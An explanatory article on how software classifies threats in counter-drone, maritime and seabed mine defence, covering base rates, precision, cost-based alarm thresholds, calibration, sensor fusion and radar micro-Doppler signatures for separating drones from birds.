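# AI threat classification in counter-drone defence, maritime security and autonomous underwater operations

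## From sensor return to threat label

Threat classification means sorting the objects that sensors detect into those that may be dangerous and those that are harmless. Software now does much of this sorting. Airports, power stations and military bases use it to watch for small drones. Coast guards and navies use it to find suspicious ships in ordinary traffic, mines on the seabed, and submarines or divers by their sound. Nearly everything the sensors detect is harmless, such as gulls, fishing boats, rocks and whales. The software labels each object, and people usually decide how to respond.

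### The chain from detection to action

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divides counter-drone work into four steps. *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a webinar from the DHS Science and Technology Directorate for emergency services that buy such equipment, lists them as detect, track or locate, classify or identify, and mitigate, which means removing or reducing the threat. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, which is the drone together with its controller and radio link.) *Countering UAS Threats in the Homeland* (Clements, 2022) gives the US military's version as detect, identify, deter and defeat. Neither list has a separate step for judging whether the drone is a threat. A flyer from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States includes one, called "discern", between "detect" and "mitigate". It means finding out whether someone intends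 harm with the drone, or whether the drone poses a risk regardless. Adding this step and separating the paired ones gives a chain of detection, tracking, classification, identification, threat assessment, decision and action.

Suppose a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, rises from behind a line of trees two kilometres from a power station. The station's radar sends out radio waves, and some bounce back off the drone. The radar then reports a detection, meaning that something that may be a drone is in view. At this point the system has little more than the object's position and the strength of its echo. What counts as a detection depends on thresholds that somebody has set. Depending on those settings, some systems report any object in view, including birds and airliners, while others try to report only probable drones.

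Software then joins successive echoes into a track, which represents a single moving object with a speed, height and heading. It can join them wrongly, for example by treating a drone that reappears from behind a chimney as a new object. Tracks also have gaps. In one test by the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, a short-range radar located the drone at least once in 65% of flights. Even with a clear line of sight, it kept track of the drone's position only 54% of the time.

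Classification assigns the track to a type, such as quadcopter, light aircraft or bird. Identification is narrower. DHS uses the word for the exact make and model, or for the hardware address of the drone's modem, but concedes that people often swap the two terms. Make and model are not enough for a decision, since thousands of people may own the same model. Identification here means establishing which particular object this is, or whose it is, well enough to act on. The drone may broadcast much of this through Remote ID, a radio signal carrying its identification and location. A neighbouring site may confirm that it planned the flight, or a guard may find the pilot. Clements notes that either the equipment or an operator may do the classifying and identifying, so a buyer has to find out which it is for a given product.

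Threat assessment is the judgement of whether someone intends to do harm with the object and is able to. At the power station, a security officer judges this from the track, the camera picture and what he knows about the neighbourhood. The decision to act belongs to whoever has the legal authority, often somebody else. In 2022 Clements wrote that, in the United States, probably only the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy could lawfully jam a drone, take over its controls or shoot it down. By December 2025 DHS was describing a route by which the FBI deputises state and local officers to do so, with training at an FBI centre. The station's security officer can log the flight, call the police or go and look for the pilot.

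State and local responders most often find the drone's pilot and ask him to land, but the DHS Science and Technology Directorate warns that a pilot with bad intentions may attack sooner when officers approach.

### Type, identity and intent

Deciding whether a drone is a threat takes a judgement beyond identifying the object. A quadcopter at a power station may belong to a hobbyist filming the sunset, to police searching for a missing person, or to somebody mapping the fence for a later break-in. The radar echo, radio link and rotor noise can be the same in all three cases. MITRE (2019), a US non-profit that does research for the government, ranks the operator's intentions above every other factor in determining the threat from a small drone, and adds that the vast majority of flights are lawful. According to *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize*, in the trade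 publication Military & Aerospace Electronics, a sensor can correctly detect a drone without providing any information about why it is there.

Evidence of intent therefore has to come from behaviour, equipment and context. *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists signs a guard might look for. The drone may fly along the perimeter or from one sensitive asset to the next, hover near windows or control equipment, or appear whenever hazardous material arrives. It may fly in the dark, have masked lights, or carry a sprayer away from farmland. Other signs are a missing Remote ID signal and a pilot who hides, or who runs when a guard approaches. None of these signs proves much alone, since a contractor inspecting the fence also flies along it and someone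 filming a sunset also flies at dusk.

CISA sorts the outcomes into three groups: harmless or authorised flights, flights that remain suspicious without enough evidence of a crime, and suspected crimes. For the middle group, it generally advises recording the incident and continuing to watch, because a later report may make the incident's significance clear. Software that offers only "threat" and "no threat" has no label for these cases.

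A ship's type is also a poor guide to whether it is a threat. Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but these broadcasts don't establish a vessel's purpose. On the seabed, an object's type is a much better guide. A live mine is dangerous whatever anyone now intends, so once a team has established that an object is a live mine, it has little left to judge.

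### How a classifier arrives at a score

A classifier is software that takes measurements of an object and returns a score for each type it covers. Some classifiers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. To build one, developers collect many recordings, such as radar tracks, and people label each with the right answer, such as "quadcopter" or "gull". The classifier starts with arbitrary internal numbers, so its first scores are arbitrary too. For each example, the training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, quadcopter tracks get high scores for "drone" and gull tracks get low ones. The developers then test the classifier on examples they kept out of training, since a good result on the training examples may only reflect memorisation.

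One of the radars that the DHS Science and Technology Directorate tested has a model of this sort. The model's inputs include the object's speed, its radar cross section (how strongly it reflects radar) and micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts such as rotor blades cause in the echo.

If the model gives the quadcopter a score of 0.93 for "drone" and the alarm threshold is 0.8, the system alerts the operator. The score measures how closely the track resembles the examples that people labelled "drone". It can be read as a 93% chance that the object is a drone only if the developers have checked scores against outcomes in conditions like those at the site. It is not a 93% chance of an attack, because the training examples did not record the pilots' intentions. If the developers included only drones and birds as possible types, the model still gives a party balloon a score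 for each.

Radio receivers often identify drones using a library of known signatures. According to the US Department of Defense guide *Counter-UAS Operations*, the receiver measures a signal's frequency, bandwidth, power, modulation and timing, and software compares these measurements with the library. A drone model that is missing from the library produces no match. DroneShield, a manufacturer, says its RfAI-3 software creates a new signature for an unfamiliar signal and shows it to the operator with a confidence rating, Military & Aerospace Electronics reports. The company planned to introduce the product from the second half of 2026, and its claim comes without test results. One drawback of this approach is that an unfamiliar signal may come from equipment that has nothing to do with drones.

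Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' data into one track or label, covers some of these gaps. Radar can detect a drone whose radio link is unknown, and acoustic sensors may pick up one that reflects radar poorly. The DHS Science and Technology Directorate recommends considering an arrangement in which radio, radar and acoustic sensors together point a camera at the object to give the operator a picture.

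### Counting the errors

A classifier can raise a false alarm by labelling a harmless object as a threat, or produce a miss by labelling a threat as harmless or not reporting it. The table shows an invented month at the power station in which 1,000 objects passed and 20 were threats, a far larger share than a real site should expect.

| | Real threat | Harmless object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 (false alarms) | 67 |
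| No alarm | 2 (misses) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects that set one off (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats (18 of 67, or 27%). Nearly three in four alarms are false, despite the high detection rate and low false-positive rate, because harmless objects far outnumber threats.

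A drone-detector vendor may describe the same month differently. Suppose all 18 detected threats were drones, and the 49 false alarms were 40 hobby and survey drones and 9 birds. The vendor would count 58 of the 67 alarms as correct, because 58 of the objects were drones, and would advertise a precision of 87%. The guard who had to respond to all 67 would count only the 18 threats as correct. An advertised precision is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know whether it measures correct identification of drones or of threats.

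Classification rates can also leave out misses, because the classifier cannot score a drone that the radar never located. In a test of a combined radar and camera, the DHS Science and Technology Directorate recorded 112 opportunities to detect a drone. The radar made 67 detections and 66 classifications, which is a classification rate of 99% of detections but 59% of all opportunities. DHS reports the 59% figure.

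### Air, surface and seabed

| | Drones in the air | Vessels on the surface | Mines on the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Radar, radio receivers, cameras, microphones | Radar, AIS, cameras, satellites | Sonar, then a camera or a diver |
| Typical confusers | Birds, balloons, aircraft, harmless drones | Fishing boats, yachts, ships with faulty AIS | Rocks, barrels, scrap |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
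| Cost of a false alarm | Closed airspace, a weapon aimed at something harmless | A wasted patrol, an innocent crew stopped and searched | Hours of work on a rock while the channel stays shut |
| Cost of a miss | Attack, collision, spying | Smuggling, sabotage, attack | A damaged or sunken ship |

The time available differs mostly because of speed. The short-range radar in the DHS test located drones at up to 4.9 kilometres. At 100 knots, the speed Clements lists for the smallest class of drone, an aircraft covers that distance in about a minute and a half. A quadcopter at 15 metres a second takes five and a half minutes. Some of that time is lost before the radar locates the drone, which took a median of 31 seconds from a clear line of sight. A cargo ship detected 20 nautical miles away and travelling at 12 knots takes an hour and forty minutes to arrive, though a speedboat leaving a marina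 allows much less time. A mine on the seabed does not move, and the time pressure comes from ships waiting to pass.

False alarms about drones can quickly disrupt air traffic. Jacob (2026), in *Counter-Drone Technologies Are Evolving*, recounts news reports that US border officials near El Paso, Texas, used a military laser against a party balloon they had identified as a drone. The aviation authority closed the airport and the airspace around it, out of concern that the laser might endanger aircraft. Delay is also risky, and the US military has lately given that risk more weight. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told commanders to weigh it alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use.

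False alarms on the seabed create work for clearance teams. *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (National Academies, 2000) explains that on a rough seafloor full of harmless objects that look like mines, an adversary needs only a few real mines for a highly effective minefield. Even an empty barrel can serve as a dummy, because the clearance team has to hunt and classify it. US Navy officers have complained about the pace of clearance for years. "We need to get faster," the head of the navy's mine warfare division said at a 2021 webinar, according to Seapower's *Mine Warfare Director*.

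### Three degrees of automation

Some software only merges duplicate tracks, ranks the rest and puts the most urgent on the screen, leaving everything after that to a person. The manufacturer L3Harris describes its Drone Guardian this way in Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview produced in partnership with the company. Its spokesman says that several sensors can generate ten alerts for one object, and that the software should correlate them before they reach an operator who is busy with other things. The interview gives no figures for how well the software does this.

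Other software recommends an action. It might label a track hostile and propose jamming, but the jamming does not start until a person agrees. The operator's task is then to check an answer rather than work one out.

Software with the widest powers may act unless a person stops it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank the candidates and time the shot, so both sorting and recommending fit this category. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, but an operator can stop the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many writers call the semi-autonomous arrangement "human in the loop" and the supervised one "human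 on the loop". The directive also covers non-lethal force, but it excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a radar that only raises alarms.

The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vessels or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are equipment and not people. Defence against a drone raid on a base fits this exemption well. Navy officers also want more automation in mine hunting, where people have the most time to look, so lack of time is not the only reason to automate. According to Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis*, they want a single unmanned vehicle that can find a mine, identify it on board and engage it without conferring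 with headquarters.

A product's design does not settle which degree of automation applies, so whoever oversees the system needs to see its operating orders and current settings as well as its specification. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The definitions may also change, since a White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

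## Setting the alarm threshold when threats are rare

Suppose a site's radar produces 10,000 tracks a day, nearly all of them birds and aircraft, and 2 of them are drones, both treated as threats for simplicity. The classifier raises an alarm for 95% of drones and 1% of everything else. On an average day, it raises 1.9 real alarms (95% of 2) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,998). Precision is 1.9 out of 101.9, or about 2%, even though the classifier labels 99% of the tracks correctly.

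These numbers are invented, but two drones a day is believable. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes an exercise in which Norwegian police detected 125 drone flights around Oslo's international airport in a single July, about four a day. Only two of those flights had approval. A pilot without approval may still mean no harm, so the base rate of threats (their share of all observed objects) is probably lower than that of drones.

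### Why the false-positive rate matters most

Detecting more of the drones barely improves precision. A classifier that caught both of the day's drones would give 2 real alarms instead of 1.9, and its precision would still be about 2%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.5% would nearly double precision, to 3.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1.9 in 9,998, or about 1 in 5,300.

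Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms were real, and he expected the person on duty to stop caring about them. At a much lower false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% only lowered the share of alarms that were real from 66% to 58%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

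Precision measured in a test applies at a site only if threats are as common there as in the test, which they rarely are. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that experimenters make dangerous events more frequent in the laboratory than in the world. *Detection of sUAS in Urban Environments using Multi-Antenna Micro-Doppler Radar* (2026) reports a detection rate of 87%, a precision of 81% and an accuracy of 86% for a drone-detecting radar. If the test had just two classes, drone and no drone, these figures imply that about 40% of the samples were drones and the false-positive rate was around 15%. At a site with 10,000 tracks a day, 2 of them drones, the same detector would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day, and its precision would be about 0.1%.

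A buyer also needs to ask what a false-positive rate is a percentage of. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a detector that listens for drones and labels each second of sound separately. By the paper's calculation, a 1% false-positive rate gives about 36 false alarms an hour if every flagged second counts as an alarm. That is more than 860 a day from one listening post, compared with 100 a day when the 1% applies to tracks.

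In *The False Positive Dilemma*, a blog post for the manufacturer D-Fend Solutions, Statman (2026) claims that the company's radio method produces "zero false positives" because it recognises the communication protocols that drones use. He gives no test results, and later in the post he claims only "minimal false alarms". His definition of a false positive also excludes alarms about harmless drones.

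If a test on n independent harmless tracks produces no false alarms, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 5,300 therefore takes about 16,000 harmless tracks without a false alarm. It takes more if the tracks are not independent, for example because many come from the same flock of gulls.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

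Bayes' rule gives the probability of a threat after an alarm. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 95% / 1% = 95. Before the alarm, the odds that a track is a drone are 2 to 9,998, or 1 to 4,999. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of 95 to 4,999, which is about 1 to 53, or a probability of 1.9%. An alarm is strong evidence because it makes a drone nearly a hundred times more likely, but the probability is still low because so few tracks are drones.

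The table shows how the same classifier performs at other base rates.

| Share of tracks that are threats | Precision | False-positive rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 1 in 9 |
| 1% | 49% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.02% (the example) | 2% | 1 in 5,300 |

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) rearranges the rule to find the likelihood ratio a classifier needs. To reach a precision α at a base rate π, the ratio must be at least [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]. At a base rate of 1%, it must be at least 99 for half the alarms to be real and 891 for nine in ten. In the drone example, the minimums are 4,999 and about 45,000. Pollanen studies software that predicts whether defendants awaiting trial will commit violence, and estimates that current tools have ratios between about 2 and 6. The formula applies to any yes-or-no alarm, including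 one that a human raises.

### The cost rule

An alarm with low precision can still be useful. Whether to act on a 2% chance that a threat is real depends on how much harm a missed threat would do compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the probability that a track is a threat, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Staying silent is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FA is smaller than p × C_miss. Rearranged, the rule is:

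alarm when p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a general version of the threshold formula that also covers the costs of correct decisions. He warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A justified alarm also costs money, since someone has to respond and the response may fail, so C_miss should be the extra loss from missing a threat compared with responding to it. It is also easy to mistakenly use the ratio of the two costs as the threshold. Example code for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, cites Elkan but gives a threshold of 1/5 for errors that cost 1 and 5, while his formula gives 1/6.

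GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists flight delays among the possible results of unauthorised drone flights near airports. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a needless runway closure at a peacetime airport costs $100,000 and a missed drone costs $400,000 on average, because most stray drones leave without hitting anything. The threshold is then 100,000 / (100,000 + 400,000), or 20%. The average alarm in the drone example has a 1.9% probability of being correct, so the airport should not close its runway based on the alarm alone.

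The costs and the base rate are different for a ship under attack. Suppose that 1 track in 20 is an attacking drone, a wasted interceptor missile costs $1 million, and a missed drone does $99 million of damage on average. The threshold falls to 1%. The base rate of 5% is already above it, so without a classifier the crew should fire at every track. With the classifier from the drone example, the probability of an attack rises to 83% if there is an alarm and falls to about 0.3% if there isn't. The crew can then hold fire on tracks that don't trigger an alarm, so the classifier is useful on this ship mainly for ruling out harmless objects.

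That threshold is right only if the worst result of a false alarm is a wasted missile. If the object might be an airliner, and the commander considers shooting one down ten times as bad as missing a drone, the threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%. An alarm at 83% then no longer justifies firing, but it easily justifies turning a camera towards the object, which has almost no downside. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, even when they all use the same score.

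### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that at each score, the proportion of objects that are threats equals the score. For example, 80% of the objects scored at 0.8 should be threats.

To check this, a tester collects scored objects that were later identified as threats or non-threats, sorts them into bins by score, for example 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of objects that were threats. *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes the usual plot of these pairs, a reliability diagram, with bins of equal width. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten predictions made with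 a confidence of 0.7. Seven should be right, so a model that gets only four right is overconfident.

Rare threats make this check slow. At two drones a day, a bin around 0.8 that should contain 40 drones and 10 harmless objects takes 20 days to fill even if every drone lands in it. Equal-width bins also work poorly for low thresholds. If the threshold is 1%, every score near it falls in the bin from 0 to 0.1, and that bin's average can look right even when the scores around 1% are wrong. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that when the threshold is known, scores only need to be reliable at that threshold. Testers can therefore concentrate on a narrow band around it.

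Good calibration also doesn't make a classifier useful. A program that gave every track in the drone example a score of 0.0002 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell a drone from a gull. Flores and colleagues make this point with a weather forecast that never changes. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, but it doesn't separate the two groups any better. Pollanen proves that if an adjustment keeps objects in the same order, the likelihood ratio at each corresponding threshold stays the same.

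A score calibrated at one base rate is inaccurate at another. Suppose developers calibrated the classifier on a collection in which half the tracks were drones. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the evidence from the track has a likelihood ratio of 4. At the site, the starting odds are 1 to 4,999, so the same track has odds of 4 to 4,999, a probability of 0.08%. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 2% at the site, and a track needs a score of 0.9998 to have an even chance of being a drone.

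If the local base rate is known, the correction is to convert the score to odds, divide by the odds of a threat in the calibration data, and multiply by the odds at the site. Elkan proves an equivalent formula, assuming that the proportion of drones has changed but that drones and harmless objects each look as they did in the calibration data. A gull colony that the developers never recorded breaks this assumption. The base rate is also often a guess, and when threats are rare, a tenfold error in it causes nearly a tenfold error in a low corrected probability.

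### Repeated looks and second sensors

A second look at the same track multiplies the odds by a second likelihood ratio. If the system raises an alarm only when both looks find a drone, and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 95 × 95, or 9,025. The odds become 9,025 to 4,999, a probability of 64%, and false alarms fall from 100 a day to one. Detection also falls, from 95% to 90%, because some drones show up in only one look. Raising an alarm when either look finds a drone would instead increase detection to 99.75% but double false alarms to about 200 a day.

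Two looks at the same gull are not independent, because whatever made it resemble a drone the first time is probably still there a second later. The second likelihood ratio must therefore be calculated from objects that have already set off the first alarm. If half the harmless objects that triggered a false alarm on the first look do so again on the second, the second ratio is 95% / 50%, or 1.9, instead of 95. About 50 false alarms a day remain, and precision rises to only 3.5%. If the second look repeats every error of the first, it adds no information.

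Tests show that errors cluster in this way. Reuter and colleagues set their acoustic detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on ordinary background sound. The rate was 17% on recordings of washing machines, 16% on chainsaws and 14% on insects, which the researchers attribute to steady, drone-like tones. A second clip of a chainsaw would have roughly a 16% chance of causing a false alarm, so a second alarm would be much weaker evidence of a drone than the overall 1% rate suggests. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that spots birds of prey so that wind turbines can stop in time. Tracking an object over time made the system's classification more robust, but paragliders still raised the false-positive rate considerably, and repeated views of a paraglider do not remove the source of the error.

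Software that multiplies dependent evidence as if it were independent produces overconfident probabilities. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayesian classifiers, which assume that an object's measurements are independent within each class. Their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although the classifiers usually rank objects in the right order. Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment instead of relying on the calculated probabilities.

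A second sensor helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. A chainsaw may sound like a drone but produces no flying radar track, and a gull may look like a drone on radar but makes no rotor noise. Two sensors can still miss the same drone, since a building that hides it from the radar may also hide it from a camera beside the radar. Adding sensors does not remove false alarms about harmless hobby drones.

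### What the remedies cost

The table applies three remedies to the drone example. The figures for the higher threshold and the second stage are assumptions. The figures for two looks are a best case because they assume independent errors.

| Setting | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Drones missed in 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 100 | 2% | 1 |
| Higher threshold (80% detection, 0.1% false positives) | 1.6 | 10 | 14% | 4 |
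| Two looks that must agree | 1.8 | 1 | 64% | 2 |
| Second stage (passes 90% of drones, 5% of false alarms) | 1.7 | 5 | 25% | 3 |

Raising the threshold takes no extra equipment or time, but stricter criteria typically miss a larger share of real targets, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes. In the table, the change removes 90 false alarms a day and adds 0.3 misses. It is worth making if a miss is less than 300 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easily true of the airport, where the ratio is four to one.

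Observing for longer can improve detection, but it delays the response. When Reuter and colleagues extended their listening window from one second to two, keeping the false-positive rate at 1%, detection at 100 to 150 metres rose from 52% to 68%. It changed little within 50 metres, where the detector already caught nearly everything. One extra second matters little, but in 20 seconds a drone flying at 100 knots comes a kilometre closer. For computer networks, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

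In two-stage screening, a sensitive detector picks out candidates and a slower, stricter check examines only those. Reuter and colleagues suggest using their detector as the first stage, to give other sensors an early cue. In the drone example, the second stage would examine 102 tracks a day instead of 10,000. If a guard with a camera needs a minute for each, the checks would take about an hour and forty minutes a day, and a drone at 100 knots would cover three kilometres during each check. The second stage's 5% error rate has to be measured on objects that passed the first stage. The harmless objects among them are the hardest at the site to tell from drones, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would be too optimistic.

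The software can label a track "unknown" when the evidence is too weak to classify it. (Recognising an object unlike anything in the training data is a separate problem.) The same cost rule shows when to check such a track. Suppose that a quick check at the airport costs $5,000 and reliably identifies the object in time to act. Checking is cheaper than ignoring the track when p × $400,000 exceeds $5,000, which is when p is above 1.25%. It is cheaper than closing the runway when (1 − p) × $100,000 exceeds $5,000, which is when p is below 95%. The average alarm has a p of 1.9%, which is between these limits, so the airport should keep the runway open and send someone to look. At 102 checks a day this costs about $510,000, against an expected loss of $760,000 from ignoring the alarms. The saving depends on having staff free to make the checks, because an unchecked "unknown" track may still be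 a drone.

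## Telling drones from birds, balloons and aircraft

Birds are the objects that counter-drone systems most often confuse with drones. Many are about as big as a small drone, reflect radar about as strongly, and fly at similar heights and speeds. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports how many tracks one drone-detecting radar formed at six sites in Britain and France. The radar covered a quarter circle with a radius of 7.5 kilometres, and the site averages ranged from 6,500 to 11,200 tracks an hour. At an international airport the average was 9,400, so the radar there takes little more than an hour to form the 10,000 tracks that the previous section's example assumed for a whole day. The classifier has to reject nearly all of these tracks, which include cars and pedestrians.

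Counter-drone systems usually rely on radar first, because it covers a wide area day and night, in all weather. A radio receiver, a camera and sometimes microphones then check or add to what the radar found.

### What a radar measures

A radar gets an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return, which is about 13 millionths of a second for an object two kilometres away. The echo's strength, corrected for distance, gives the object's radar cross section, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

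None of these three measurements reliably separates small drones from birds. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the smallest drones have radar cross sections far below 0.01 square metres, so a radar sensitive enough to detect them also detects large numbers of birds. Drones often fly slower than 10 metres a second, and those with rotors can hover, so their echoes get lost among those from trees and buildings. Many radars remove such clutter by discarding echoes from anything that is barely moving towards or away from them. *μDopplerTag* (2026) notes that this also discards echoes from drones that hover or fly across the radar's line of sight. The track then stops on the operator's screen, and the drone may appear as a new object when it moves off again.

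Crewed aircraft are usually easier to tell from small drones because they are larger and faster, and most carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity. Large military drones resemble crewed aircraft in radar cross section, speed and altitude, so the radar echo is little help in determining whether there is a pilot on board.

### Micro-Doppler

An object moving towards a radar raises the frequency of the echo, and one moving away lowers it. The size of this Doppler shift is:

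shift = 2v / λ

Here v is the object's speed along the line to the radar and λ (lambda) is the radar's wavelength. The factor of 2 is there because the movement changes the wave twice, on its way to the object and on its way back.

A drone's rotor blades move much faster than its body, so they can produce larger Doppler shifts in a radar echo. If a blade is 0.12 metres long and turns 100 times a second, its tip moves at 2π × 0.12 × 100, or about 75.4 metres a second. A 10 GHz radar has a wavelength of 0.03 metres, so when the tip moves straight towards the radar, the shift is 2 × 75.4 / 0.03, or about 5 kHz. Half a turn later the tip is moving away, and the shift is minus 5 kHz. Points closer to the hub move more slowly and produce smaller shifts. If the whole drone approaches at 10 metres a second, its body has a shift of about 0.67 kHz, and the echo from the blades spreads up to 5 kHz on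 either side of that. This spread is the micro-Doppler signature. It is widest when the rotor is edge-on to the radar and disappears when the radar points straight up at the rotor, because the blades then move neither closer to the radar nor further from it.

Bird wings also produce micro-Doppler, but they move far more slowly. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors for classification of Drones and Birds*, give a typical rate of five to seven wingbeats a second.

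Software usually displays the signature as a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency shift on the other. Its appearance depends on how long each look lasts. *Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars* (Tsakirakis, 2022) reproduces an example in which looks of 5 milliseconds show a drone's blades as separate flashes, while looks of 100 milliseconds show steady lines on both sides of the body's echo. The lines appear because the echo repeats regularly. A rotor with two blades looks the same after every half turn, so at 100 turns a second its lines are 200 Hz apart. The four rotors of a quadcopter seldom turn at exactly the same speed. *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) simulated rotors at 85, 90, 95 and 100 turns a second, and each line split into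 four. A helicopter's blades turn more slowly, and Tsakirakis notes that they tend to show up as flashes, which helps to tell a helicopter from a drone.

Many recent classifiers pass the spectrogram as an image to a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise visual patterns. White and colleagues took AlexNet, a network that other researchers had trained on more than a million ordinary images, and retrained only its last layers to distinguish drones from birds.

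### Why the signature fades

A radar loses the echo from a drone's rotors at a much shorter distance than it loses the drone itself. Ahmad and colleagues say that rotors can return an echo 15 to 20 decibels (about 30 to 100 times) weaker than the body's. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar loses the rotors at about 32 to 42% of the distance at which it loses the body. A radar that can just detect a drone's body at six kilometres would lose the rotors between 1.9 and 2.5 kilometres. Beyond that, it can still track the drone but lacks the feature that best separates drones from birds.

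A low radar frequency makes small rotors harder to detect. The two radars at the University of Birmingham operate in L-band, with a wavelength of about 22 centimetres, so the blade in the worked example would shift their echo by only 0.7 kHz instead of 5 kHz. A blade much shorter than the wavelength also reflects little energy. White and colleagues recorded strong rotor lines from two large drones with blades around 20 centimetres long, but none from the DJI Mini 2, a popular quarter-kilogram model with 6-centimetre blades. One benefit of low frequencies is that birds' wings also produce less micro-Doppler.

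Thin plastic blades are nearly transparent to radar, and guards or ducts can hide blades completely. *μDopplerTag* proposes stickers that make each drone's blades reflect a recognisable pattern, but they only help with drones whose owners agree to fit them.

Finally, the radar may not observe the drone for long enough. Separating lines 200 Hz apart takes at least 5 milliseconds (1/200 of a second), and longer in practice. One wingbeat takes about 170 milliseconds. A radar that rotates once every 2.4 seconds with a beam two degrees wide has each object in view for only 13 milliseconds at a time, which may be enough to detect a rotor but not a wingbeat. The Birmingham radars avoid this problem by "staring", or continuously illuminating their whole field of view. They process about half a second of echo at a time and can separate shifts 4 Hz apart.

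The range at which micro-Doppler is useful therefore depends on both the radar and the drone. White and colleagues recorded rotor lines from a large drone with plastic blades at 2.7 kilometres, although the lines fluctuated at that distance. *Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, by Mehta, Bolic and colleagues, states that radars cannot detect micro-Doppler beyond 500 metres and that it works only for metal rotors, which is too pessimistic as a general rule.

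Roof fans, generators and air-conditioning units can produce a similar signature, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A roof fan would look like a drone that stays in one place. The operator might suppress alarms from that spot, but this would also suppress alarms for a real drone hovering there. Flocks are harder to dismiss because they move. Several birds flying together produce several lines, which White and colleagues say can resemble the signature of a large drone's rotors.

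### Classification by flight path

When the radar cannot detect the rotors, a classifier can still use the track. Tsakirakis lists features such as average speed, acceleration and curvature, and how much the speed and heading vary. These features work because a drone often flies steadily between programmed points, while a bird turns and changes speed more often. Over several minutes, a drone may also repeat a shape drawn by mission-planning software, such as a racetrack loop.

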